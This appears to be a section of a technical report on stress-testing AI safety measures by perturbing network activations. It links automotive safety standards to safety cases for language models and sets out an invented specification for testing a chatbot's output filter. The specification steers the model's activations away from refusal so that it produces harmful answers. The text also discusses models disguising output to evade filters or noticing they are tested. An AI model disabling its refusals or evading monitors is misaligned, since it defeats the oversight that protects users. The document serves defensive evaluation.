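Hawkins gives a worked example of testing under PAS 8800, in which a network must detect stop signs in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. Testers add artificial haze to the images and find that the chosen network keeps the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5. Haze gives the stress test a natural unit because cars encounter it on the road. The testers perturb only the images, not the network's internal values. Hawkins leaves random hardware failures to ISO 26262.

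UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists topics that a safety case must address, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. When UL published the first edition in 2020, it said the standard does not define pass or fail criteria for safety. Developers could include an activation test in a UL 4600 safety case but would have to justify their own pass rule. The scope of the third edition, as reproduced by ANSI, also excludes most details of information security.

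UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the standard's third edition would appear in 2027 and adapt Part 6, on software, to machine learning. Part 6 recommends corrupting a program's variables, so it would be the natural place to specify whether activations count as variables.

### Perturbation results in a safety case

Che and colleagues present their stress tests as a contribution to safety cases for language models, and cite a 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues. The proposal distinguishes several arguments a developer could make, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from doing so, and that it can be trusted not to. Perturbation results would play a different role in each argument.

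Casper's proposal for closed models is an argument from inability. With an invented score, it runs as follows:

1. After fine-tuning on a few examples, the model scores at most 30% on a hazardous task.
2. No prompt brings out more of the ability than this fine-tuning does.
3. Therefore no user can get it to score above 30%.

The tampering test provides only the first step of the argument, which depends mostly on the second. The results from 64 out of 65 models support the second step, but those with Cascade, the multi-turn attack, count against it. If the developer replaced fine-tuning with activation perturbations, the second step would have almost no support.

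Activation tests are more useful for refuting such an argument. If noise raises a model's score on a large test well above chance, the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks the knowledge. The developer would then have to argue that users cannot access that knowledge, which requires different evidence.

In an argument from control, the developer assumes that the model misbehaves and shows that other safeguards would contain it. Perturbing the model's activations can produce the misbehaviour, whether or not a prompt could. But this misbehaviour may be too easy to catch. For example, a steered model might write out a dangerous recipe in plain words, while a model trying to get past a filter could disguise it. A developer should therefore treat a good result as a likely upper limit on how well the safeguards perform.

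Arguments from trust would rely on experiments like Anthropic's, in which researchers suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. This use is currently the weakest of the three, because good behaviour may only mean that the steering failed or that the model detected the steering.

### A specification for one campaign

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a 32-layer model, with a separate filter that reads every answer before the user sees it. The model refuses nearly all harmful requests, so the company has little evidence of how well the filter catches harmful answers. The specification below perturbs the model's activations to make the refusals fail, so that the filter can be tested on harmful answers. All of its settings are invented.

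| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | One named version of the model, its number format, the system prompt and the filter |
| Safety mechanism under test | The filter |
| Requests | Random choices from a pool of 2,000 harmful requests that nobody used to build the filter or the perturbation; each used for at most one counted answer |
| Location | All 4,096 activations at the output of layer 16 |
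| Perturbation | A vector pointing away from refusal, calculated from a separate set of requests |
| Size | 5%, 10% and 20% of the layer's typical activation length, tried in that order until the model gives a harmful answer |
| Timing | From the last token of the request until the answer ends |
| Expected response | The filter withholds the entire answer, the user sees a fixed message and the system logs the event |
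| Controls | 300 harmless requests without the perturbation and 300 with it at 20%; the filter may block at most three in each group |
| Pass rule | The filter stops all of the first 299 harmful answers, and both controls succeed. Two people judge the answers without seeing the filter's decisions. Garbled answers do not count. Fewer than 299 harmful answers means no result |
| Claim that a pass supports | With 95% confidence, this filter stops at least 99% of the harmful answers that this procedure produces from this pool |
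| Claims that a pass does not support | That the model would refuse without the filter; that the filter stops 99% of harmful answers obtained with prompts, or any fixed share of disguised ones; that harmful answers are rare in use; that the weights are safe to publish; that the next version would pass |

The figure of 299 comes from the same sampling calculation as for car chips. If 60% of the requests led to a harmful answer at one of the three sizes, the company would need about 500 requests to reach that number. Without the controls, a filter that blocked everything would pass. The perturbed control also catches a filter that reacts to a disturbed model's odd wording rather than to harmful content.

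If the filter misses an answer, the team can run it on the same text again without perturbing any part of the system. The missed answer is ordinary text, so the filter's weakness is real even if no prompt could produce the activations that led to the answer. Piper and colleagues similarly traced their monitor's defect to settings that real cars use.

Perturbing the company's own model produces answers in the style that the filter will handle in service. It also tests the rest of the chain, including whether the software holds back an answer before its opening words appear on the user's screen. Giving the filter harmful texts from another source, such as a model without safety training, would be cheaper, and the company should probably do that as well.

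The company also has to report every attempt. A filter that stops slightly less than 99% of harmful answers has almost a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the company ran the test three times with new requests and published only the best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 14%.
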